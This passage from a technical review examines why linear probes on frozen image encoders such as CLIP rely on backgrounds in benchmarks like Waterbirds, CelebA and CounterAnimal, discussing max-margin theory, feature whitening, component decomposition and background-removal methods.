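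$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{background}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

If $r=0.04$, the background's weight is at least 0.6, so the background supplies at least 0.6 of the required margin even though its scale is no larger than any other feature's. The probe can reach that margin with a smaller weight norm if it sorts most images by background and uses the core features only for the few exceptions.

### Memorizing the exceptions

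In this literature, memorizing an image means fitting it through details that don't carry over to other images. This might seem to require more features than images. CLIP's ViT-L/14 has 768 features after its projection, and Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so a probe on CLIP would seem unlikely to memorize them.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the max-margin classifier can depend more on a large-scale spurious feature than on a perfect core feature, even with fewer features than examples. This holds if the minority of examples where the spurious feature doesn't match the label is small enough given the number of noise features. In the paper's simulation, a linear model with 300 features was trained on 1,000 examples. The spurious feature had ten times the core feature's scale and matched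 the label in 90% of cases. The model classified every training example correctly, but on new data it got about 90% of the majority examples right and only about 30% of the minority examples.

The closest experiment with real photographs is in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), a follow-up to the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues passed the Waterbirds images through a frozen ResNet-18, multiplied the features by a random matrix and set negative values to zero. They then fitted an unpenalized logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 of these random features. This was a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, and they could vary the classifier's capacity without changing the encoder.

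When the loss was weighted so that each group counted equally, the best worst-group accuracy, 73.4%, came from a model with only 90 random features, which misclassified 17.7% of the worst group in its training data. Models large enough to fit every training image reached at most 57.6% on the worst group, even though their average accuracy was better. Without the group weights, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so a small probe trained with plain ERM is also vulnerable to spurious correlations.

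The group weights stop helping in large models because, as noted above, multiplying an image's loss doesn't change the max-margin classifier. Sagawa and colleagues instead discarded majority images, which does change it. They cut every group to the size of the smallest, which kept only 4.6% of the Waterbirds training images, yet larger models then did better both on the worst group and on average.

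Their explanation differs a little from the one in the worked example: the background is attractive because it is less noisy than the core feature, rather than because of its scale. A classifier that uses the background has to memorize only the minority images, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize a fixed fraction of all images. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core one. With balanced groups, larger models did better.

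*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) adds that memorization can bring the training loss to zero, after which training no longer pushes the model towards the core feature. The paper's remedy detects memorization from predictions on held-out images and adjusts the model's scores during training.

### What whitening changes

Whitening makes every $\lambda_k$ equal to 1, so the penalty becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$ and is no longer lower for the background. Whitening requires neither group labels nor knowledge of the spurious attribute.

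Holstege and colleagues work out the result for a setting like the worked example, but with some randomness in the core and background features. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that randomness before scaling, let $\zeta=1+\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between background and label. As the numbers of images and noise features grow together, with more features than images, the contributions to the score approach

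$$\text{core: }\frac{\zeta-\rho^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2},\qquad \text{background: }\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2}.$$

The expression no longer depends on the background's scale. In the simulation, $\sigma=0.1$ and the background matches the label in 90% of cases, so $\rho=0.9-0.1=0.8$. The core then contributes about 0.97 and the background about 0.02, compared with 0.51 and 0.49 in the worked example with 100 minority images.

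These limits are optimistic for the simulation's actual size of 1,000 examples. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 noise features, the formula from the proof gives weights of about 0.64 for the core and 0.28 for the background. Most new minority examples would still be classified correctly, but the background keeps a substantial weight.

Whitening sometimes doesn't change the classifier. On whitened data, the max-margin classifier minimizes the sum of the squared margins while keeping each margin at least 1. When there are enough features to fit any labels, it makes every margin exactly 1. In the fuller version of the worked example, where the classifier can use a separate noise direction for each image, all margins are already 1, so whitening leaves the classifier unchanged.

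CLIP on Waterbirds is a more promising case because it has fewer features than images. Holstege and colleagues prove that in this case, if the core feature is free of noise, the whitened classifier uses only that feature. Their proof relies on a theorem by Puli and colleagues that any linear classifier with equal margins on all examples must ignore the background in this setting. Puli and colleagues pursue the same goal by changing the loss so that it rises again once a margin becomes too large.

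Whitening is riskiest when the number of features is close to the number of images. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training set, and rescaling them to unit variance amplifies noise. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the estimated variances before rescaling.

### Experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

For their main image experiments, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the biased images, then fitted a new logistic regression to its features. They weighted both classes equally in the loss and chose the penalty by class-balanced validation accuracy, so they used no group labels at any stage. Their Waterbirds validation set was as biased as the training set, with 13 waterbirds on land instead of the usual 133.

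Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardized ones. It also helped significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language task in which the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute in MultiNLI is the presence of negation words such as "not", which often appear in contradictions.

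The Waterbirds figures imply that standardization lowered worst-group accuracy by about ten points. Standardized features can still be correlated, and if 100 of them carry the same background signal, the direction they share can have a variance of up to 100. Octadion and colleagues standardized their CLIP features, which might partly explain their low probe scores.

To check the mechanism, Holstege and colleagues calculated $w^\top\Sigma w/w^\top w$ for each classifier, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. This ratio is high when a classifier relies on directions of large variance. It was high on unprocessed features, and whitening lowered it a lot. Whitening also lowered it on MultiNLI but didn't improve worst-group accuracy, so the spurious attribute there may not lie along directions of large variance. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if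 the features that vary most are the misleading ones.

Whitening can also remove useful information. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that whitening the text embeddings of eight language models lowered classification accuracy for every model on all seven datasets, in one case by 11 points. Those tests did not measure reliance on a spurious attribute.

The main weakness of the Waterbirds result as evidence about CLIP probes is that the encoder had already been fine-tuned on the biased images, as had the DINO transformer that Holstege and colleagues tested as a second image encoder. Fine-tuning may have increased the background's variance in the features, which would give whitening more to correct. A frozen CLIP encoder has not trained on these images, so whitening its features could help much less.

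### The nearest test on frozen CLIP features

There seems to be no published test of whitening frozen CLIP features on a biased dataset. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP's image vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so whitening would change the features somewhat, but whether it would improve worst-group accuracy is unknown.

The nearest experiment, from *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026), learns a linear map instead. The method looks for pairs of training images from different classes that a frozen encoder places unusually close together. It trains the map to push these pairs apart and to pull together dissimilar images of the same class, then fits a logistic regression to the transformed features. It uses class labels but no labels for the spurious attribute.

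One of their datasets is UrbanCars, where the task is to tell urban cars from country cars. It has two spurious attributes, the background and an object next to the car. Each UrbanCars figure below comes from a single run and is the lowest accuracy among the groups in which both attributes point to the wrong class.

| Dataset | Frozen encoder | Ordinary probe | Probe after the learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
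| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 px | 73.7 | 80.0 |
| UrbanCars | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38.7 | 83.9 |
| UrbanCars | SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 62.9 | 87.1 |
| UrbanCars | DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 80.7 | 83.9 |

Changing only the geometry of CLIP's frozen features can therefore raise worst-group accuracy considerably. But the map uses the class labels and the similarities between particular images, so it isn't a form of whitening. It helps much less with DINOv3, where an ordinary probe already does well.

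The ordinary CLIP probe's 73.7% on Waterbirds is higher than the 57% to 69% of most ERM probes described earlier. Mertia and colleagues weighted both classes equally when fitting it and used larger images, so the comparison with the older figures isn't exact.

They also measured something close to the premise of the variance argument. On UrbanCars, the CLIP vectors of two images with the same class and background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowers this to 0.589, and changing only the class lowers it to 0.584. This implies that the background shifts the average vector about 94% as far as the class does. So in CLIP's features for these images, the background is about as large as the core feature, not five times as large. If a background of this size were the only spurious attribute, the classifier in the worked example would still classify new minority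 images correctly. But UrbanCars has two spurious attributes, which together can outweigh the class.

The balance may be worse for birds. Images separate clearly by the spurious attribute and poorly by class in plots of pretrained CLIP features by You and colleagues. These plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which distorts distances, so they are only weak evidence about variances.

### Slow training and unclear birds

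A probe can also rely on the background when the max-margin classifier would not. Nagarajan and colleagues studied gradient descent on the simple two-number example, where the background's weight should eventually vanish. They found that its weight relative to the bird's shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving this relative weight requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. At any given time, the relative weight is larger when the correlation is stronger.

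Researchers separated the effect of stopping training early from the max-margin effect by copying images. They started with a dataset in which every image appeared once with a matching spurious feature and once with a conflicting one, then repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies can't change the max-margin classifier, yet neural networks trained on the copied data relied more on the spurious feature. The same effect can affect published CLIP probes that stop training after a set number of passes through the data.

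These arguments all assume that the features identify the bird. If the bird is small, blurred or poorly represented by the encoder, the background carries information that the bird features lack. In the Waterbirds training set, water is 19 times as common behind a waterbird as behind a landbird (95% against 5%), so the ideal classifier for such data follows the background unless the evidence from the bird favours the other class by more than 19 to 1. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear regression, in which relying on the spurious feature can lower the error on data like the training data.

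Whitening doesn't remove the incentive to use the background. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 1 in the formulas of Holstege and colleagues makes both the core and the background features much noisier, and the whitened classifier then gets 0.40 from the core and 0.24 from the background. Better bird features or balanced groups would reduce the background's share.

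## Where the background is stored in CLIP's features

The explanations in the previous section depend on how an encoder arranges its features. If CLIP stored information about the bird in some entries of its output vector and the background in others, a probe could give the background entries no weight. Several studies have examined how closely CLIP and similar encoders match this arrangement.

### Attention heads that respond to location

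Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, which gather information from the patches of the image, and a small network called an MLP. Every head and every MLP adds a vector to a running total, from which the model produces its output. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this to write CLIP's image vector as a sum of contributions from its components, $z=\sum_i c_i$.

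"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" tests what a component does by replacing its contribution with its average over many images, so that it no longer distinguishes one image from another. Doing this to all the MLPs of a ViT-L/14 lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by only about one point. Nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, where some heads have recognizable roles. The texts that best describe one head's output include "Urban subway station" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", while those for another include "Majestic soaring birds". Removing heads tied to the background raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 48% to 73%.

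Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to image encoders that have no text encoder. They learned a linear map $f_i$ for each component so that the mapped contributions sum to roughly CLIP's vector for the same image. They kept each map close to a rotation, which preserves the relative sizes of features.

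Balasubramanian and colleagues then score every component for a feature such as location. They describe the feature with a few words (sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky, marsh) and take the space spanned by the words' CLIP text vectors. The score for component $i$ is the correlation, over ImageNet images, between $\Pi f_i(c_i)$ and $\Pi\sum_j f_j(c_j)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection onto that space. A component scores highly if its location signal varies with that of the whole representation. They use continuous scores because they found that one component often encodes several features and one feature is often spread over several components.

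For Waterbirds, they picked the ten components of each model that scored high for location but not for birds, and set each one to its mean over the dataset. They also rebuilt the dataset without background photographs that already contained birds. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after.

| Encoder | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 72.7 → 79.0 |
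| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 87.4 → 91.3 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 90.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 98.3 → 98.6 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 92.7 → 94.4 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 87.5 → 88.7 |

CLIP gained the most, and the average rose for every model, so these components seem to have helped little in classifying birds. DINOv2 needed almost no correction. ERM probes on a DINOv2 encoder of the same size reach about 84% to 90%. The test here is zero-shot, so no probe has learned from biased images. That may explain much of the difference from those probes, and the cleaner backgrounds may explain some of it.

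Even when separate heads write the background and the bird, a probe may be unable to separate the two, because its input is only the sum of the heads' outputs. Suppose that one head writes the background as $a=\pm1$, another writes the bird as $b=\pm1$, and both write along the same direction. The output is then $a+b$, which is 0 both for a waterbird on land and for a landbird on water. Setting the first head to its mean recovers $b$ perfectly, but no classifier could use the original output to tell those two groups apart. CLIP's features clearly don't mix background and bird this completely, since balanced retraining works well on them.

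The heads are not entirely separate either. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares the minority images that zero-shot CLIP classifies correctly with those it gets wrong. It treats heads that matter more in the wrong answers as background heads and those that matter more in the right answers as bird heads. Besides these, it finds a representation of the association between class and background. Removing the location heads would probably leave some of that association in place.

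### An embedding as object plus background

In May 2026, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* put forward a simpler picture, in which the embedding of a scene is close to the sum of an object part and a background part. The study pasted random objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures. With $v_a$ for the embedding of the object alone, $v_b$ for the background alone and $v_{a,b}$ for the combined picture, all scaled to length one, it computed

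$$S=\frac{v_{a,b}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{a,b}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}.$$

Among base-size transformers, SigLIP 2 averaged 0.91 and CLIP 0.82, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for encoders trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2.

A score of 0.82 is less impressive than it looks. About a third of the embedding's squared length ($1-0.82^2\approx0.33$) lies outside the direction of the sum. CLIP's image vectors also point in roughly similar directions, which raises the score regardless of what the pictures show. If every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6, three unrelated pictures would score $\sqrt2\cdot0.6/\sqrt{1.6}\approx0.67$. Scoring each picture against the wrong object and background would show how much of the 0.82 comes from this similarity, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

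Additivity wouldn't protect a probe from the influence of the background. If $z\approx v_{\text{bird}}+v_{\text{background}}$, the probe's score is about $w^\top v_{\text{bird}}+w^\top v_{\text{background}}$, and a water background adds the same amount to the score for every bird. The study suggests that additivity may be why these models make background errors. DINOv2 has the lowest additivity of the base-size transformers and much better ERM probes than CLIP.

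### Training CLIP to discard the background

The study's method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), uses the sum to isolate the object. It cuts out a bird, pastes it onto ten random backgrounds, and averages the embeddings from the frozen encoder. The bird part is the same in all ten, while the differences between the backgrounds tend to cancel. The average, scaled to length one, becomes the bird's anchor $\mathbf a$. BAP then unfreezes the encoder and trains it on new pictures $\hat x$ of the same bird to minimize

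$$1-\frac{f_\theta(\hat x)^\top\mathbf a}{\lVert f_\theta(\hat x)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf a\rVert}.$$

Finally, it freezes the encoder again and fits an ordinary ERM probe to Waterbirds.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-B/16 encoders when the background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of the training images. Zero-shot results are the same in both cases. RoboShot and DIAL remove background information from embeddings without training on the task. WiSE-FT averages the original and fine-tuned weights, and PruSC trains a pruned version of the network. The control trains the encoder on the same pasted pictures as BAP, but with an ordinary classification loss, and then fits the probe.

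| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| RoboShot | 58.0 | 58.0 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| DIAL | 59.7 | 59.7 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| BAP, zero-shot | 72.1 | 72.1 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Linear probe | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| LP-FT (probe, then all weights) | 72.6 | 23.8 | 70.3 | 19.4 |
| WiSE-FT | 67.0 | 22.0 | 67.3 | 21.7 |
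| PruSC | 56.4 | 36.9 | 57.1 | 38.8 |
| AFR | 89.1 | – | 91.3 | – |
| DFR | 91.3 | – | 92.2 | – |
| Control | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| BAP, linear probe | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

(An earlier section wrongly said that there seemed to be no published Waterbirds probes of SigLIP 2.)

Two of the baselines form a matched pair, which is rare for CLIP. At 95%, full fine-tuning after a probe beats the probe alone by 11 points with CLIP, about the same lead that Kumar and colleagues found with AdamW. At 100%, the lead disappears. The change was larger with a CLIP ConvNeXt encoder, where fine-tuning was 16.8 points ahead at 95% and 12.6 behind at 100%. On a second task, telling men from women when most training pictures show men on construction sites and women in kitchens, fine-tuned CLIP was 30.8 points ahead at 95% and 0.4 behind at 100%. Fine-tuning seems to make better use of the few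 exceptions at 95%, as Ghosal and colleagues suggested, and has no advantage at 100%, where there are none. The comparison is imperfect because the probe's loss gives extra weight to the rarer class, and no such weighting is described for fine-tuning.

BAP's own results are very good, but the 100% condition is less strict than it sounds. Waterbirds uses all 11,788 birds in CUB, and BAP excludes those in the validation and test sets from its pretraining, which leaves at most the 4,795 training birds. The encoder therefore trains on these birds against many backgrounds before the probe trains on the biased pictures. BAP also needs a mask for each bird, although rough masks work nearly as well as perfect ones.

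Averaging over backgrounds doesn't seem to matter much on Waterbirds. With a single background per anchor, worst-group accuracy was still 87.1%. Replacing the anchors with two random perpendicular vectors, one for each class, gave 90.2%, although accuracy collapsed on natural photographs. The background is removed mainly by the training that forces many pictures of one bird onto a single point. The anchors' lead over the control also depends on the starting weights. At 100% correlation, it was 28 points for a CLIP model trained on LAION data but under 4 for OpenAI's original CLIP (91.1% against 87.4%).

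BAP cut zero-shot recognition of ocean scenes from 81% to 1%, and of rainforests from 79% to 5%. Unmodified CLIP evidently holds a great deal of information about the kinds of background that Waterbirds uses. Fine-tuning all the weights afterward on biased Waterbirds images sharply lowered worst-group accuracy, so the study recommends keeping the encoder frozen after BAP. Freezing helps here only because BAP has already removed the background information.

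### When the background is known but hard to remove

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to remove the background from a frozen encoder's features. They used an ImageNet ResNet-50, a RegNetY with SWAG and ImageNet training, and a base-size DINOv2, but not CLIP.

They first looked for individual entries of the feature vector that respond to the background. They used a mask of each bird to measure how strongly the pixels inside and outside the mask influence each entry. They kept the entries that respond most to the bird and fitted an unpenalized logistic regression to them. To check whether the original entries were special, they repeated this after randomly rotating the feature space.

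They then trained a linear autoencoder, which splits the features $z$ into a part $z_y$ that predicts the label, a part $z_c$ that predicts the background, and a remainder. Its loss is

$$\text{CE}(\hat y,y)+\text{CE}(\hat c,c)+10\lVert\hat z-z\rVert+50\,\text{HSIC}(z_y,z_c).$$

The first two terms measure the errors in predicting the label and the background, the third measures the error in reconstructing the features, and the last measures the statistical dependence between the two parts. Training the autoencoder requires group labels, because images in the training data are repeated until all groups are equally large. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

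| Features used by the linear classifier | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Entries that respond most to the bird | 67.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| The same after a random rotation | 55.8 | 85.6 | 89.2 |
| The 20 directions of largest variance | 51.3 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| Label part of the autoencoder | 78.7 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
| Its 20 directions of largest variance | 81.7 | 90.4 | 94.0 |

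(The second row uses 100 entries for the ResNet-50, 350 for the RegNetY and 700 for DINOv2. The third uses the same numbers except for the ResNet-50, where it uses 300.)

Dropping entries helped the two convolutional networks but not DINOv2, where keeping only 100 entries lowered the score to 79.8%. DINOv2 seems to have few entries that encode only the bird or only the background. Its probe is still the best of the three, so a robust probe doesn't require separate entries for the bird and the background.

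Because the autoencoder's encoder is linear, any linear classifier on $z_y$ is also a linear classifier on the original features. The better classifiers were therefore available from the start, and ordinary training passed them over. The fourth row fits the variance argument of Holstege and colleagues: the directions of largest variance in the original features are worse than the full set for the minority groups. (Some of that loss comes from discarding information about the bird, as overall accuracy also fell.)

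A little geometry shows how features can be separable and still entangled. Let $u$ be the direction in which the features differ between the two kinds of bird, $v$ the direction in which they differ between water and land, and $\theta$ the angle between them. The smallest weights that give $w^\top v=0$ and $w^\top u=1$ have length

$$\lVert w\rVert=\frac{1}{\lVert u\rVert\sin\theta}.$$

If the object and background directions are 30 degrees apart, a probe that ignores the background needs a weight vector twice as long as it would at a right angle to respond equally strongly to the object. This makes the squared penalty four times as high, which is one more reason a probe trained to keep its weights small, such as a max-margin classifier, may use the background.

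### Patches that match the text better than the bird does

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, grouped each image's patches into clusters and compared them with a general text such as "a photo of a bird". On Waterbirds, the background patches matched the text better than the bird patches did, while on CelebA the face patches matched better than the surrounding ones.

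This result largely follows from how the paper identifies the object. On Waterbirds, it treats the cluster that matches the text less well as the bird, while on CelebA it treats the cluster that matches better as the object. These choices almost guarantee the sign of the difference.

Their pruning experiments are better evidence, because one method doesn't use the clusters. It keeps only the half of the patches that best match the text. The table gives zero-shot worst-group accuracy for a ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP.

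| Patches kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.8 | 79.6 |
| Half, by match with the text | 18.5 | 74.0 |
| Half, by attention (FastV) | 59.3 | 75.6 |
| Half, after blacking out the presumed background | 67.3 | 64.7 |

On Waterbirds, keeping the cluster of patches that better matches the text severely hurts performance, while keeping the other cluster improves it. The cluster that matches less well therefore probably contains the bird in most pictures. On CelebA, choosing patches by text hurts performance only slightly more than choosing them by attention.

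Zawish and Davy think captions are responsible, because a consistent background such as water can become more closely tied to a class name than birds of many shapes and colors. Another possible explanation is that the patches have exchanged information through attention by the last layer, so a patch of sky may match "bird" because of the bird elsewhere in the picture. A patch's location therefore doesn't tell us for certain what information it holds.

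These results apply most directly to zero-shot classification, which compares images with text. A probe learns its own weights, which need not emphasize the same features as the text encoder. Any method that cuts away a region, including BAP, is limited on CelebA because gender is visible in the same face that the hair belongs to.

### Can a linear probe extract the bird?

Dai and Joshi (2024) tested this question directly on CLIP in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations* and concluded that the answer is yes. Their evidence comes from DFR, a method that uses group labels. DFR achieved a worst-group accuracy above 75% on more than 25 of 29 CelebA attributes correlated with gender, such as eyeglasses and narrow eyes.

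They also tried to remove the background from the features of an ordinary ERM probe. They used the same kind of projection as Zhu and colleagues, but removed the part of an image's vector that lies along the CLIP vectors of one or more background pictures instead of those of the class names. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was as follows.

| Linear classifier on CLIP features | Vision transformer | ResNet |
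|---|---|---|
| ERM probe | 72.3 | 61.4 |
| ERM probe, 20 random nature pictures projected out | 82.4 | 62.8 |
| ERM probe, the image's own background projected out | 88.2 | 79.3 |
| ERM probe, background erased from the image | 91.1 | 87.2 |
| DFR | 85.7 | 80.4 |

The ResNet probe's 61.4% is another sign that Zhang and Ré's 7.9% was an artifact of training. Comparing the first and fourth rows shows that the background accounts for roughly 19 points of the transformer's worst-group error and 26 points of the ResNet's. The remaining errors occur even without a background, so the probes have trouble with some of the birds themselves.

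The table also shows why results from removing a known attribute are weak evidence about an ordinary probe. Every method that closed most of the gap received information that ERM lacks: the background picture, a mask, or group labels. The ordinary probe receives only images and class labels. The background correctly indicates the class in 95% of those images, and nothing in the probe's loss identifies it as the part to discard.

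Higher accuracy after a direction is removed from the features does not prove that the direction held the spurious information. On CelebA, Dai and Joshi projected out the features of pictures of bald celebrities of the same gender, which raised the transformer probe's worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 83.9% but lowered its average accuracy from 94.8% to 87.6%. Projecting out the text vector of a meaningless string of letters and digits also raised worst-group accuracy, to 61.7%. That string contains no information about gender, so part of the gain probably comes from a change in how readily the probe predicts "blond".

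## CLIP and ImageNet models on animals in unusual surroundings

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that zero-shot CLIP lost more accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet when wild animals were photographed against unusual backgrounds. CLIP's features describe backgrounds in detail, but its high accuracy on unusual versions of ImageNet had suggested that pretraining might have taught it not to depend on them. An encoder that has seen bears in many places, for example, could help a probe recognize bears whatever the background.

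### How CounterAnimal sorts its photographs

The CounterAnimal dataset comes from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife photographs. For each animal that is also an ImageNet class, its creators took the latest 300 to 800 pictures, removed unclear or mislabelled ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand with categories such as water, snow, grass and sky.

They then classified the pictures with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million captioned images from the LAION collection. It had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest accuracy became the hard group. They kept only animals whose accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. (The project's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, uses the names "common" and "counter"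 for the two groups.)

This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For example, polar bears are on snow in the easy group and on grass in the hard group, and the selecting model's accuracy on them falls from 97.6% to 70.9%. With about 150 photographs of each animal per group, a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the smallest gap among the 45 animals is 10 points.

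The groups therefore reflect one CLIP model's errors, and a hard background is not necessarily rare. Wang and colleagues checked this afterwards by searching a larger LAION collection for each animal's name and counting the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more common for 36 of 44 animals. African hunting dogs, for example, appeared 78 times on grass (easy) and 3 times by trees (hard). Arctic foxes were an exception, with 23 pictures on snow (easy) and 26 on grass (hard).

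The next table compares OpenAI's CLIP models with ImageNet-trained networks of the same type. It gives percent accuracy on easy photographs, then on hard ones, with every animal weighted equally.

| Network | CLIP, zero-shot | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.0 → 40.7 | 81.4 → 66.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 64.3 → 45.2 | 81.8 → 68.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 69.1 → 45.6 | 79.8 → 64.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.1 → 56.6 | 85.0 → 75.0 |

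In each pair, CLIP's accuracy drops between 5 and 8 points more than the ImageNet model's from easy to hard photographs. Less accurate models tend to drop more, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI's larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, matches the ImageNet ViT-B/16 on easy photographs, at 85.4%, but is almost 5 points behind on hard ones.

The ImageNet networks have an advantage because they trained on labelled photographs of exactly these classes, while zero-shot CLIP has to match each picture to a name. Because the results are for zero-shot CLIP, they don't show how well a linear probe on its features would do.

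### What happens when an ImageNet network picks the backgrounds

A test built from one model's errors is biased against that model and others like it. The model used to select the images has the largest drop of all the CLIP models tested, 30.2 points. Its drop shrinks to 23.5 points with OpenAI's 80 prompt templates instead of the single prompt used for sorting.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to make the selection, and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table shows the drop from easy to hard photographs, in points.

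| Network | CounterAnimal: CLIP | CounterAnimal: ImageNet | CounterAnimal-I: CLIP | CounterAnimal-I: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

On CounterAnimal-I, the ImageNet networks' accuracy drops more than CLIP's. Their average drop rises from 13.6 to 23.0 points, while CLIP's stays about the same (20.6 and 19.1). CLIP's advantage is small if we leave out the ResNet-50 used for the selection, and the ImageNet networks are still more accurate on the hard photographs in all four pairs.

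CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP relies on some background cues of its own, but poor evidence that ImageNet training is more robust in general, because the ranking depends on which model's errors were used to build the test. The two kinds of model probably also rely on many of the same cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted each class's images by how strongly they show its spurious cues and measured how much accuracy 89 models lost between the images with the strongest cues and those with the weakest. The losses for individual classes were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

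### Bigger models and cleaner data

Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested does worse on the hard photographs, but the drop is smaller for larger models. Among models trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs, the drop is 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14.

More data of the same kind helps little. For ViT-L/14, going from 400 million LAION pairs to two billion reduced the drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. The drop was much smaller with strictly filtered data, at 10.2 points with DFN-2B, which contains pairs that a trained network selected, and 9.4 with DataComp-1B. The DataComp model scored 89.3% on easy photographs and 79.9% on hard ones, close to the best ImageNet network (89.1% and 81.5%). Part of this improvement reflects higher accuracy, but Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusions after adjusting for it.

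*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIPpy, a CLIP-like model trained on 12 million image-text pairs, was less sensitive to the background on Waterbirds than OpenAI's CLIP. This also suggests that the amount of training data isn't decisive.

### Is the background really to blame?

Photographs with different backgrounds often differ in other ways. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues that such differences, together with confusion between similar species, explain most of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal.

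Their method looks for the part of a picture that supports CLIP's answer. It groups the image patches into a few clusters with similar features. It then blocks the encoder's attention to one cluster at a time and measures how far the similarity between image and text falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked, the importance of the cluster is

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}.$$

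When CLIP gives a wrong answer, the study compares the image regions important to that answer with an automatically generated outline of the object. If those regions lie mainly outside the outline, the study counts the error as background-driven. For the other errors, the language model GPT-4o judges whether the right and wrong classes look alike.

On CounterAnimal, CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the easy errors and 7.3% of the hard ones were background-driven, while about 60% of all errors were confusions between similar classes. Background-driven errors rose from about 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for about a tenth of the difference in error rate.

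One of Wang and colleagues' own results fits the idea that similar species account for much of the drop in accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 drops 15.1 points when its first answer has to be right, but only 2.9 points when the right answer can be anywhere in its top five.

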